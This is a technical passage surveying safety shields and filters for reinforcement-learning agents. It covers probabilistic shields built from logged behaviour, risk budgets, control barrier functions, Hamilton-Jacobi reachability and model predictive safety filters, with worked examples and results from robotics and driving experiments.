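A shield can assume how the agent would have behaved in situations the shield doesn't observe. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have behaved as safely as possible in all of them, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it would have behaved as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total called incurred risk. Suppose the agent has passed through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_t$ and made choice $d_k$ in state $s_k$, where a choice can be a random mixture of actions. Then

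$$\text{incurred risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\bigr).$$

The term in brackets is the extra risk the agent accepted by not choosing the safest action. $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of reaching step $k$ by the path the agent actually took, given its choices. The shield allows a choice if the total is at most the risk limit minus $V_{\min}(s_0)$, the lowest risk achievable from the start. Otherwise it allows only the safest actions.

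In the example with two junctions, the limit is 0.2 and the lowest achievable risk is 0.1, so the allowance is 0.1. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide at the first junction and then behaves as safely as possible, its risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is therefore 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is within the allowance, so the optimistic shield accepts the choice.

The pessimistic shield starts from the highest possible risk and adds up how much the agent has reduced it:

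$$\text{incurred safety} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl(V_{\max}(s_k) - Q_{\max}(s_k,d_k)\bigr).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the probabilities of failure if the agent makes the riskiest choices from then on. The shield accepts a choice other than the safest only once this total is at least $V_{\max}(s_0)$ minus the limit, which is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071 in the example. If the agent tosses its coin and then makes the riskiest choices, its probability of failure is 0.5 × 0.271 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.2305. The incurred safety is then only 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405, so the pessimistic shield blocks the second shortcut. If the agent definitely took the detour, the incurred safety would be 0.081, and the shield would allow the second shortcut.

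The refusal was justified if the agent intended to take the second shortcut in every case, because its total risk would have been 0.2305. The optimistic shield would allow this plan because it counts only the risks on the path taken. The second shortcut brings the incurred risk to 0.0855 after the first shortcut and to 0.090 after the detour, both below 0.1. The optimistic shield does even worse in the example with two rooms. It never stops the reckless robot, because driving off the ledge in either room adds 0.5 to the incurred risk, which equals the allowance.

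Heck and colleagues prove that each shield has one of the two properties from the theorem. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, because the extra risk on one path can't exceed the extra risk of the whole policy. The pessimistic shield always enforces the limit. Each also has a weaker form of the other property. The optimistic shield blocks a choice if no safe policy could have produced the agent's behaviour so far, and the pessimistic shield allows a choice if no unsafe policy could have produced that behaviour.

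The δ-shield lacks even these weaker properties in some models. With δ = 0.5 and a risk limit of 0.2, it permits an action with a risk of 0.4 if the safest action has a risk of 0.2. It can also block an action in a model where every policy is safe.

### Building a shield from logged behaviour

In the two-room example, a shield can let the robot drive off the ledge in either room 1 or room 2, but not both, and still enforce the limit. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it couldn't permit any further policy without becoming unsafe. They prove that every MDP has at least one saturated shield, and often there are many. The best one for a particular agent permits the risks that agent tends to take, which suggests building the shield from a log of the agent's behaviour.

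The procedure starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions. It then goes through the log, which lists the agent's choices and the history before each one. For each entry, it calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield also permitted that choice. To do this, it works backwards through the recorded histories, taking the riskiest permitted choice at each point and assuming the safest behaviour wherever the record ends. If the result is within the limit, the shield permits the choice from then on. Otherwise, the shield continues to block it.

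Suppose the log first shows the robot driving off the ledge in room 1. Permitting this raises the highest possible risk to 0.5, which is acceptable. If a later entry shows the robot doing the same in room 2, permitting that too would raise the risk to 1, so the program rejects the entry. The order of the log therefore affects which choices are permitted, and accepting an early choice of little value can leave too little acceptable risk for a more useful one later.

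Unlike this offline version, the online version starts with no log and learns while the agent operates. It keeps the shield fixed during each episode. After the episode ends, it tries to add the choices that the agent proposed. The shield therefore blocks a new risky choice the first time and may permit it from the next episode on.

Heck and colleagues show that adding an acceptable choice immediately, rather than between episodes, can break the limit. Suppose the coin sends the reckless robot to room 1 in the first episode. The shield hasn't permitted anything risky yet, so the limit still allows it to add the robot's choice, and the robot drives off the ledge. If the coin had sent the robot to room 2, the shield would have added the choice there for the same reason. The robot fails in both cases, even though each version of the shield would have been safe if it had been in place from the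 start. Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield fixes its rules before the coin toss. If it has already permitted the choice in room 1, it will block the choice in room 2 however the coin lands.

### What the shields did in simulation

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four models. The first was the slippery corridor with a pit, which has 15 states. The second and third were drone-delivery tasks, with 1,859 and about 87,000 states, in which the drone had to avoid obstacles and a zone with other drones. In the fourth, which has 797 states, a power manager had to serve as many requests as possible before its battery ran out. They tested three agents in each model: a greedy one that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random. With three risk limits for each model, this made 36 combinations.

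The table shows some of the results for greedy agents. Each entry gives the probability of failure, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

| Model | Limit | No shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield | Offline shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.000 (2.0%) | 0.100 (20.4%) | 0.100 (20.2%) |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.047 (83.9%) | 0.050 (84.8%) |
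| Smaller drone task | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.001 (21.1%) | 0.049 (25.4%) | 0.050 (25.9%) |
| Smaller drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.240 (about 100%) | 0.160 (53.8%) | 0.200 (65.6%) |
| Larger drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0.139 (91.5%) | 0.197 (73.3%) | 0.200 (74.3%) |

The difference between the shields is clearest in the power manager. The additive δ-shield allowed almost every action and left the risk at 0.479, almost ten times the limit. The offline shield reduced the risk to 0.050 and still allowed 84.8% of the agent's actions. In the corridor, the δ-shield instead blocked nearly every action, although the limit left room for some risk. The δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations.

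It did better in a few cases. In the larger drone task with a limit of 0.2, it stayed within the limit and allowed 91.5% of the greedy agent's actions, clearly more than any of the shields with a guarantee. But its designers could find out that it stayed within the limit only by calculating or measuring the risk afterwards.

The other simple shields added little. The original δ-shield behaved exactly like a classical shield, because in all four models the lowest achievable risk is zero. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive, and the optimistic shield often allowed almost everything. The weights in their formulas probably explain this. When a model has many branches, any single path has a tiny probability, so an agent can hardly accumulate enough incurred safety for the pessimistic shield to allow more actions, or enough incurred risk for the optimistic shield to block more.

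Most of the failure probabilities are exact calculations from the model, but those for the online and optimistic shields are estimates from simulated 50-step episodes, so they seem to leave out failures after step 50. In the power-management task, for instance, the optimistic shield allowed practically every action of the greedy agent, yet its estimated risk was about 0.16, far below the 0.479 without a shield. The online shield's guarantee follows from the proof, so it doesn't depend on these estimates.

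The offline shields used a million steps of logged behaviour, though in most cases they were nearly as permissive after about 40,000. Heck and colleagues also tried a memoryless version that treats all histories ending in the same state alike. It needs less data, because an action allowed in a state is allowed regardless of how the agent got there. With the random power manager and a limit of 0.05, it allowed 98.9% of actions, compared with 84.1% for the version with memory. But in the corridor example from the table, it allowed only 2%.

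The constructed shields need more computing time and memory than the simpler ones. These are the ranges across the four models, for greedy agents and a limit of 0.2:

| Shield | Queries per second | Additional memory |
|---|---|---|
| Additive δ-shield | 2,200–3,000 | 1–14 MB |
| Optimistic | 1,500–2,400 | 2–10 MB |
| Pessimistic | 1,700–2,600 | 2–10 MB |
| Offline | 1,600–2,300 | 40–391 MB |
| Offline, memoryless | 1,200–2,500 | 27–194 MB |
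| Online | 700–1,800 | 72–432 MB |

The offline and online shields solve a small optimisation problem to decide whether a mixture of actions is acceptable, and the online shield also takes time to update. Longer episodes slow the online shield considerably. In the smaller drone task, it handled 2,200 queries per second with 10-step episodes and 300 with 200-step episodes. These speeds are averages, as are those for the classical shield.

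### Letting the agent divide up its risk

The impossibility theorem applies to shields that receive only the agent's history and its current proposal. A shield can do better if the agent must also declare how much risk it reserves for each possible next state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the agent a risk budget that starts equal to the limit. With every action, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, must not exceed the current budget. No state's budget may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from that state, which is 1 if the agent has crashed.

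At the first junction, the robot has a budget of 0.2. If it takes the shortcut, it has to set aside 0.1 × 1 for a possible crash. That leaves 0.1 for the other 90% of cases, or a budget of about 0.111 at the second junction. The second shortcut has a risk of 0.19, so the robot can't simply take it. If the robot takes the detour first, it still has its full 0.2 at the second junction and can take the shortcut there. In the two-room example, it has to declare before the coin toss whether it is reserving its risk for room 1, room 2 or partly for each.

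Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the agent can learn under this shield is within the limit, and that the best of them earns as much reward as the best safe policy. The second guarantee requires exact values for the lowest achievable risks, but with good approximations the reward is still close to that of the best safe policy. In their six test environments, the shielded agents stayed within the limit during and after training. One environment was a version of *Pac-Man* with more than 100,000 states relevant to safety.

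This method can slow training because the agent has to learn how to divide its budget as well as how to act. Unlike the other shields, it also can't simply be added to an existing agent that only proposes actions.

All the guarantees from Heck and colleagues and from this budget method assume that the shield knows the true probability of everything that affects safety. If the shortcut's risk of a crash is 15% in reality but 10% in the model, a robot that takes one shortcut will fail 23.5% of the time, although the shield calculates 19%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget method to models that give a range for each probability.

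## Barrier functions and reachability values for continuous systems

The shields described so far look up each state in a table or search a finite model. When quantities such as distance and speed vary continuously, designers can sometimes avoid dividing them into cells by finding a formula that assigns each state a number, negative if the state is dangerous and nonnegative if it is safe.

The robot on the slippery floor has such a formula. In the worst case, it needs 5 free squares to stop from speed 3, 2 from speed 2, and none from speeds 0 and 1. Subtracting this stopping distance from the number of free squares gives a negative result in exactly the seven states that the backward computation marked as dangerous. An action is safe if the result stays nonnegative wherever the robot slides. Four stopping distances and a subtraction therefore replace a 40-state table. The result also measures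 how close the robot is to danger, which a list of safe states does not.

### How fast the margin may shrink

For the robot that brakes at 2 m/s², the number is the spare distance, $d - v^2/4$. Control theorists call such a function a barrier function, $h(x)$, if it meets two requirements. It must be negative in every failure state. And from every state where it is nonnegative, the system must have an action for which

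$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\gamma h,$$

where γ is a positive constant that the designers choose. The margin $h$ may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what remains of it, and when it reaches zero it may not shrink at all.

This condition keeps $h$ from becoming negative. The derivative of $e^{\gamma t}h$ is $e^{\gamma t}(dh/dt + \gamma h)$, which the condition makes nonnegative, so $e^{\gamma t}h$ never falls below its starting value and $h(t) \geq h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) states the result for any controller that varies continuously with the state and meets the condition throughout the safe set.

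Let $u$ be the robot's acceleration. The distance shrinks at rate $v$, so $dh/dt = -v - vu/2$. At 2 m/s, the condition becomes $-u \geq 2 - \gamma h$. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the robot may keep its speed when $h = 2$ m, must brake at 1 m/s² or harder when $h = 1$ m, and must brake fully when $h = 0$.

The distance $d$ alone would not work as a barrier function. It shrinks at rate $v$ however hard the robot brakes, so a fast robot near the wall has no action that meets the condition.

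In discrete time, the condition is

$$h(x_{k+1}) \geq (1-s)\,h(x_k),$$

with $s$ above 0 and at most 1. After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-s)^k$ times its starting value, so again it can't become negative. With $s = 1$ the rule only requires that the next state be safe, which is the one-step check from the first section. Smaller values make the check intervene earlier. The table shows when a robot at 2 m/s may keep its speed for another 0.1 s, which uses up 0.2 m of its spare distance.

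| $s$ | Spare distance needed | Total distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | 1.2 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 0.2 | 1.0 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.1 | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |

The value of $s$ affects comfort and performance but not the proof. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) tested values from 0.2 to 1 on an electric motor, and smaller values produced earlier and smoother corrections.

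The proof for the continuous version requires the condition to hold at every instant, but a computer checks it only at intervals. With γ = 20, the condition allows the robot to continue toward the boundary at 2 m/s when it is 0.1 m inside the safe set. If the next check comes 0.1 s later, the robot will by then be 0.1 m outside the set.

### The smallest correction

In many machines, the action $u$ affects the rate of change of the state $x$ linearly, so $dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u$. The barrier condition is then $a \cdot u \geq b$, where $a = G(x)^\top \nabla h$ and $b = -\gamma h - \nabla h \cdot f(x)$. For the robot at 2 m/s, $a = -1$ and $b = 2 - \gamma h$.

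The permitted actions all lie on one side of a plane. If the proposed action $u$ is on that side, the filter executes it. If not, the filter has to add some vector $c$ with $a \cdot c \geq b - a \cdot u$, and it should choose the shortest one. Since $a \cdot c$ is at most $\|a\|\,\|c\|$, the length of $c$ must be at least $(b - a \cdot u)/\|a\|$. It can be that short only if $c$ points in the same direction as $a$. The corrected action is therefore

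$$u^* = u + a\,\frac{\max(0,\; b - a\cdot u)}{\|a\|^2}.$$

*PoSafeNet* (2026) derives the same formula from the general optimality conditions for constrained problems.

Suppose a vehicle can accelerate and steer, with $a = (-1, 2)$ and $b = 1$, and the agent proposes $(0, 0)$. The shortfall is 1 and $\|a\|^2$ is 5, so the filter adds $(-0.2, 0.4)$, which is gentle braking with some steering. Measuring steering in different units would change the balance between braking and steering, so designers have to scale the components sensibly.

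With two components, the formula takes about a dozen additions, multiplications and divisions. The number of operations grows in proportion to the number of components, and the formula requires no search.

The formula does not account for actuator limits, however. It can give a braking command of 3 m/s² for a robot that can manage only 2, and capping the command at 2 leaves the condition unmet. It also handles only one condition, and a correction that satisfies one can violate another. With several conditions or actuator limits, the filter generally has to solve a quadratic program, which finds the action closest to the proposed one among those that satisfy a list of linear conditions.

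A quadratic program may have no solution even if each of its constraints comes from a valid barrier function, because the constraints can conflict. For example, a car may have to brake at 1.5 m/s² or more to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but at 1 m/s² or less to avoid being hit from behind.

Small optimization programs can still be solved quickly. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, has five conditions on a three-dimensional torque. At most three independent conditions can determine the answer at once, so the software can try all 26 combinations, including the one with no conditions. If no combination gives a permitted torque, it applies the policy's original action, capped at the motors' limits. This protects the motors but doesn't enforce the safety conditions. Wabersich and colleagues instead solved the program for their motor in advance for all possible inputs, dividing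 the inputs into 127 regions, each with a linear rule. Finding the region and applying its rule takes at most 28.04 microseconds.

### A safety layer with estimated coefficients

The correction needs $a$ and $b$, which normally come from a model of the machine. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, estimated them from data. Their method watches a safety signal $q$, such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle, that must stay at or below a limit $C$. A small neural network takes the current state and produces the coefficients $g(x)$ of a linear prediction:

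$$q(x_{k+1}) \approx q(x_k) + g(x_k)\cdot u.$$

Requiring the prediction to be at most $C$ gives a condition of the same form as before, with $a = -g$ and $b = q(x_k) - C$, so the same formula corrects the action. If there are several signals, the method assumes that at most one limits the action at any moment and corrects for that one.

Dalal and colleagues trained the coefficients on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks. In two tasks, a ball had to follow a target inside a line segment or a cube. In the other two, a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. A network with ten hidden units was enough. The agents with the safety layer had no violations in ten runs of each task, and they learned faster. On the spaceship tasks, only these agents learned a reasonable policy. Penalising agents for approaching the walls didn't prevent violations at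 any margin the researchers tried.

Training on episodes that repeated one random action throughout made the predictions more accurate but the safety layer worse. Varied data seem to matter more than low average error, because the correction depends on estimating how the signal responds to different actions.

The method also predicts only one step ahead, so it has no safe set in the sense of the first section. Dalal and colleagues compensated by setting the limits inside the true boundary, for example at 0.1 and 0.9 for a ball confined between 0 and 1. Our robot would need a margin of about 1 m to stop safely from 2 m/s, but the layer would then keep it a metre from the wall even when it was moving slowly.

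*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the layer on six harder simulated tasks, along with its own method, the unrolling safety layer. This method learns to estimate the long-term cost of an action, then adjusts the agent's proposal in up to 20 small steps that reduce this cost. During training, it also penalises the agent for risky proposals. The table gives the percentage of time steps with a violation after training.

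| Task | No safety method | Linear safety layer | Unrolling safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor on a circular path | 48.4 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Zhang and colleagues blame the linear layer's violations on errors in its linear model and on its short horizon. Their setup also put the layer at a disadvantage, because the safety signal in all six tasks was 1 after an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, whereas Dalal and colleagues designed the layer for smooth quantities that give advance warning. The unrolling layer was much safer, but it earned less than half as much reward among the hazards. It took 2.5 ms to choose an action, compared with 0.8 ms for the linear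 layer and 0.5 ms for an agent with no safety method.

More recent work keeps the formula but replaces the one-step prediction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to estimate safety over a longer period, then approximates that estimate with a linear function around the proposed action. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) obtains the coefficients from a learned Lyapunov function, a type of function that control theorists use to prove that a system settles down. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its conditions from barrier functions and builds the correction into the policy so that the learning algorithm can account for it.

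### Working backwards to a value for every state

The hardest part is finding a barrier function. For linear systems, Wabersich and colleagues start from any convex safe set that has the system's resting state in its interior. They calculate the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state, and subtract that factor from 1. The result is 1 at the resting state and 0 on the edge, and they prove that it is a barrier function. For a chain of five inverted pendulums, which has ten state variables, computing a slightly reduced safe set took about a second, while a classical method for the exact set hadn't finished after 24 hours.

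Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method that also covers nonlinear systems. It starts from a margin function $\ell(x)$, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the robot, this can be the distance to the wall. The value of a state, $V(x)$, is the smallest margin the system will reach from that state under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. For the braking robot, the best control is full braking, which brings it within $d - v^2/4$ of the wall. The spare distance is therefore also the robot's Hamilton-Jacobi value.

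The computation begins at the end of a chosen period, where the value is just the current margin, and works backwards:

$$V_k(x) = \min\Bigl(\ell(x),\; \max_u \min_w V_{k+1}(f(x,u,w))\Bigr).$$

Here $w$ is the disturbance. This is the same game as in the table of safe actions, but with numbers instead of marks. For example, the slippery-floor robot might be at speed 3 with 4 free squares. Overshooting the wall counts as a negative number of free squares.

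1. With no steps left, its value is 4.
2. With one step left, it brakes and may slide, which leaves it at speed 2 with 1 free square. The value falls to 1.
3. With two steps left, braking and sliding again would take it one square past the wall, so the value is −1.
4. More steps change nothing, because by then the robot can stop.

The final value agrees with the formula, since 4 free squares minus a stopping distance of 5 is −1. If the computation ends before the values settle, a nonnegative value means only that the system can stay safe for the period the computation covered.

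The states with nonnegative final values form the maximal safe set. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop et al., 2025) explains that the value also satisfies the discrete barrier condition throughout that set. Computing the value therefore gives both the maximal safe set and a barrier function for it.

### Expensive to prepare, cheap to use

As the time steps shrink, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, and the classical way to solve it is to store a value at every point of a grid. Like a shield's table, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable and 4 bytes per value:

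| State variables | Grid cells | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 40 KB |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 MB |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 400 MB |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 TB |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 40,000 TB |

The computer must also update every cell many times, and the computation typically takes minutes to hours, according to *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026). Once it has finished, a runtime check only has to read the values around the current state and interpolate between them. Designers have therefore usually done the computation before the system starts, but the stored values become outdated if the wind, the obstacles or the machine itself changes.

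Small reachability problems no longer need to be solved in advance. Weekly and Bayen wrote a solver for graphics processors that computes a whole three-variable grid in 9 ms and a four-variable one in 16 ms, fast enough to repeat at every control step. The four-variable grid had only 31 points per variable, or about a million cells. Faster hardware shortens the computation, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If computing time grew only in proportion to the number of cells, the same resolution would take about 15 seconds with six variables and four hours with eight.

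### Neural networks in place of the grid

A neural network can represent the value without storing a grid. DeepReach, a widely used method, trains a network so that its output satisfies the differential equation at randomly sampled states and times. It needs no examples of correct values, because training measures error by how far the output is from satisfying the equation. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) extends this to systems with no known formula for the best action and worst disturbance by finding both numerically during training.

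With uniform sampling, much of the training covers states that are obviously safe or obviously unrecoverable. Dallas and colleagues instead generated trajectories that only just stay safe and trained on states near them, using a racing car with eight state variables as their system. With a small training budget, this reduced the failure rate of a two-layer network from 66% to 30%. Longer training reduced failures to 8%, which is still far from a guarantee. Each computation took about 3 ms on a real car. In the reported test, the filter kept a human driver within the edges of an oval track, slowing the car before the turns.

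Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, return to the backward recursion. They split the period into short windows, train a network for the last window, freeze it, and use it as the starting point for the window before. To find the best action, they compare the predicted values at the upper and lower limits of each control, so they don't need the network's slope. They tested the method on problems with up to 80 state variables. It also worked on a physical radio-controlled car, in a version that took more than 16,000 inputs describing the car's surroundings.

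In October 2026, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, used this training method for a filter on a full-sized electric car. The network also receives the shape of the track ahead and the friction between the tyres and the road, so one network can serve many tracks and surfaces. At each decision, the filter does the following:

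1. It assembles 129 candidate actions, including the driver's command, the extremes of the controls, random variations and the action of a learned recovery policy.
2. It predicts the next state for each candidate and scores all 129 in one batch.
3. It keeps the candidates that satisfy the discrete barrier condition and executes the one closest to the driver's command. If none passes, the recovery policy takes over.

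This replaces the closed formula, which needs a linear condition. A sample of 129 actions can miss a better one, but this reduces only performance, not safety, if the value and the predicted state are correct.

In simulation, the unfiltered controller left the track in every trial. With the filter, it stayed on all 11 tracks not used in training, at friction coefficients from 0.4 to 2.0. On the real car, a professional driver tried to leave the track and failed in every session. The filter changed 84% of the driver's commands.

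These results depend on a good estimate of friction. When the true coefficient was 0.92, an estimate 0.2 too low led to violations in 40% of simulated trials, and one 0.2 too high led to violations in 43%. An error of 0.3 in either direction raised the rate to about 90%. A low estimate is therefore not automatically safe. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the filter's overcautious commands can themselves make the car leave the track when it has more grip than estimated. In real driving, they tested only errors of up to 0.12 and had no violations. The filter tracks only the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel could cross the edge without counting as a violation.

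Some failures are easier to recognise in an image than to define by a formula. Nakamura and colleagues trained a filter from camera images to stop a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag. People had labelled the images only as safe or failed, and a network trained on such labels tends to produce a margin that changes abruptly. If the braking robot's margin were +1 before a crash and −1 after it, its value would be +1 throughout the safe set and would give no warning until the robot reached the edge. Nakamura and colleagues therefore penalised steep changes in the margin. They also trained the value on actions typical of the robot's ordinary policy, because the filter has to evaluate those actions. With this filter, the robot completed its task safely in 80% of trials, compared with 38% with a filter that simply switched to a safe policy near the edge.

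### Losing the proof and getting some of it back

The induction from the first section works for an exact value or a valid barrier function, but not for a network trained to approximate one. If the network overestimates the value, the filter can approve an action that makes failure inevitable. Feng and colleagues penalise overestimates more heavily in training, and Nakamura and colleagues subtract a small allowance from the network's output. Both steps make dangerous errors less likely but do not rule them out. Sahin and colleagues describe their network as an "uncertified certificate" and report how often it worked.

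To restore the proof, the designers have to show that the barrier condition holds in every state of the claimed safe set, and that the set contains no failure states. One approach uses SMT solvers, programs that search for a state that violates a logical formula. If the solver finds one, the designers can add it to the training data and try again. If it proves that none exists, the learned function is a true barrier function for the model. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), such solvers scale poorly to deep networks because their running time grows exponentially.

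Another approach relies on a limit to how quickly the condition's margin can change. If the condition holds at one state with a margin of 0.1, and the margin can't change by more than 10 per unit of distance, then the condition holds everywhere within 0.01 of that state. Testing enough states can cover the whole set, but in six dimensions this again requires an enormous grid. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses linear bounds on a network's output, which can determine whether the condition holds across a whole region at once.

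Designers can also accept a weaker guarantee. Wabersich and colleagues show that if a learned barrier function is never wrong by more than ε, the system converges to within ε of the safe set, whereas the exact function guarantees that the system never leaves the set. In their vehicle simulation, the learned filter was only slightly faster, taking 5.47 ms per step compared with 5.95 ms for the exact one, although its timing is easier to predict. Statistical tests on sampled states can instead bound the probability that a learned value is wrong, but Sahin and colleagues note that such bounds usually apply to one fixed model and safety requirement, not to a network that covers many road conditions.

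## Looking for an escape plan at every step

A barrier function or reachability value has to be correct for every state the system might enter, which makes it computationally demanding and hard to verify. But a running system is in only one state at a time, so a check can approve an action if it finds one plan that would keep the system safe afterwards. It can search for that plan when the agent proposes the action.

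### Simulating the fallback

The cheapest check tries out a single plan that the designers chose in advance. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, calls this method model predictive shielding. It needs a model of the system, a fallback policy, and a set of resting states in which a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. At each decision, the check does the following:

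1. It predicts the state that the agent's action would lead to.
2. From that state, it simulates the fallback for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a resting state without a failure, the check lets the agent's action through. Otherwise it executes the fallback's action.

For the braking robot, the simulation leads to the same decisions as the formula $d \geq v^2/4$, but the check doesn't need the formula. If someone puts a box in front of the wall, the designers only have to add the box to the simulation, whereas a table computed in advance would need to cover every place where a box might be.

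A state is recoverable if the fallback can safely bring the system from there to rest within $N$ steps. The recoverable states form a safe set, so the induction from the first section applies.

A short lookahead makes this check more cautious, whereas it makes the online shield for *Snake* less safe, because this check's simulation has to end with the robot at rest. With five steps of braking, a robot that started at 2 m/s would still be moving at 1 m/s when the simulation ended, so the check would reject the action. The computing time of Bastani's check grows in proportion to $N$.

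Some systems don't stay at rest by themselves. Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that has to move right while balancing a pole, which falls from upright at the slightest disturbance. He therefore used a feedback controller near the upright position and computed in advance a region in which it provably keeps the pole within its limits. The agent had trained on 200-step runs, and over that length it was safe even without the check and earned more reward than with it. Over 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unchecked agent visited were safe, while the checked agent remained safe throughout. A version with only the feedback controller, and no policy for getting back to the region from outside, was also safe but could hardly move.

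This check either accepts the agent's action or replaces it completely. Backup barrier functions also simulate a fallback, but they feed the result into a quadratic program that changes the agent's action as little as possible. Safari and Hoagg (2026) note in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* that both approaches rely on the same fixed controller to steer the system to the resting region and hold it there, so the recoverable states may be only a small part of the maximal safe set. Researchers have tried to enlarge that part by using several fallbacks or by running the agent's controller longer in the simulation before the fallback takes over.

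*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead reduces the reward an agent loses when the check intervenes, without making the check easier to pass. After a refusal, a planner looks for recovery actions that also earn reward, such as driving around an obstacle instead of stopping in front of it. The fixed fallback must still be able to recover from every state in the plan.

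### Letting an optimiser find the plan

A predictive safety filter searches for an escape plan instead of testing a fixed one. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, formulate the search as an optimisation problem that the filter solves at every step. Let $u_L$ be the agent's proposed action. The filter chooses actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ to

$$\text{minimise } \|u_0 - u_L\|$$

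subject to

$$x_0 = \text{the current state}, \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i), \qquad x_i \in X_i, \qquad u_i \in U_i, \qquad x_N \in S_N.$$

The function $f$ is the model. The sets $X_i$ and $U_i$ contain the permitted states and actions at step $i$ of the plan, and they shrink as $i$ increases to leave room for errors in the model. $S_N$ is the terminal safe set, from which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The system executes only $u_0$, and the filter plans again at the next step.

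The objective depends only on the plan's first action. If any safe plan starts with the agent's action, the filter keeps that action. Otherwise, it picks the closest action that starts a safe plan. For example, at 2 m/s with 1.05 m left, it would brake the robot at about 1.5 m/s², while a simple switch would brake at 2 m/s².

The terminal set can be small and simple because the filter can certify any state from which a plan of $N$ steps reaches it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, suggest using a region around a resting state in which a linear controller works.

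### How one plan supplies the next

After approving an action, the filter must still be able to find a safe plan at the next step. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. The following argument shows that it holds when the model is exact and the terminal controller always keeps the system in the terminal set.

1. Suppose the filter has found actions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that lead through permitted states $x_1, \dots, x_{N-1}$ to a state $x_N$ in the terminal set.
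2. The system executes $u_0$. Because the model is exact, the system is now in $x_1$.
3. Take the remaining actions $u_1, \dots, u_{N-1}$, and add the terminal controller's action at $x_N$.
4. This is a new plan of $N$ actions. Its states up to $x_N$ were already part of the old plan, and its final state is in the terminal set because the controller doesn't leave it.

So a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. The filter may find a better plan, but it never needs one.

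Wabersich and Zeilinger's original method requires only that the terminal controller keep the system within its limits forever, even if the system leaves the terminal set. The plan in step 4 could then end outside the set, and the problem with $N$ steps might have no solution. But without the added action, the remaining $N-1$ actions still end in the terminal set. The algorithm therefore tries the full horizon first, and if that fails, it solves the problem with one step fewer. After $N$ failures in a row, the system has reached the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over. As soon as the full problem has a solution again, the horizon returns to $N$.

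### Leaving room for model errors

If the model is slightly wrong, the system doesn't arrive exactly at $x_1$, and the rest of the old plan may break a limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger solve this by reducing the limits at step $i$ of the plan by a fraction

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\bigl(1 + \sqrt{\rho} + \dots + \sqrt{\rho}^{\,i-1}\bigr).$$

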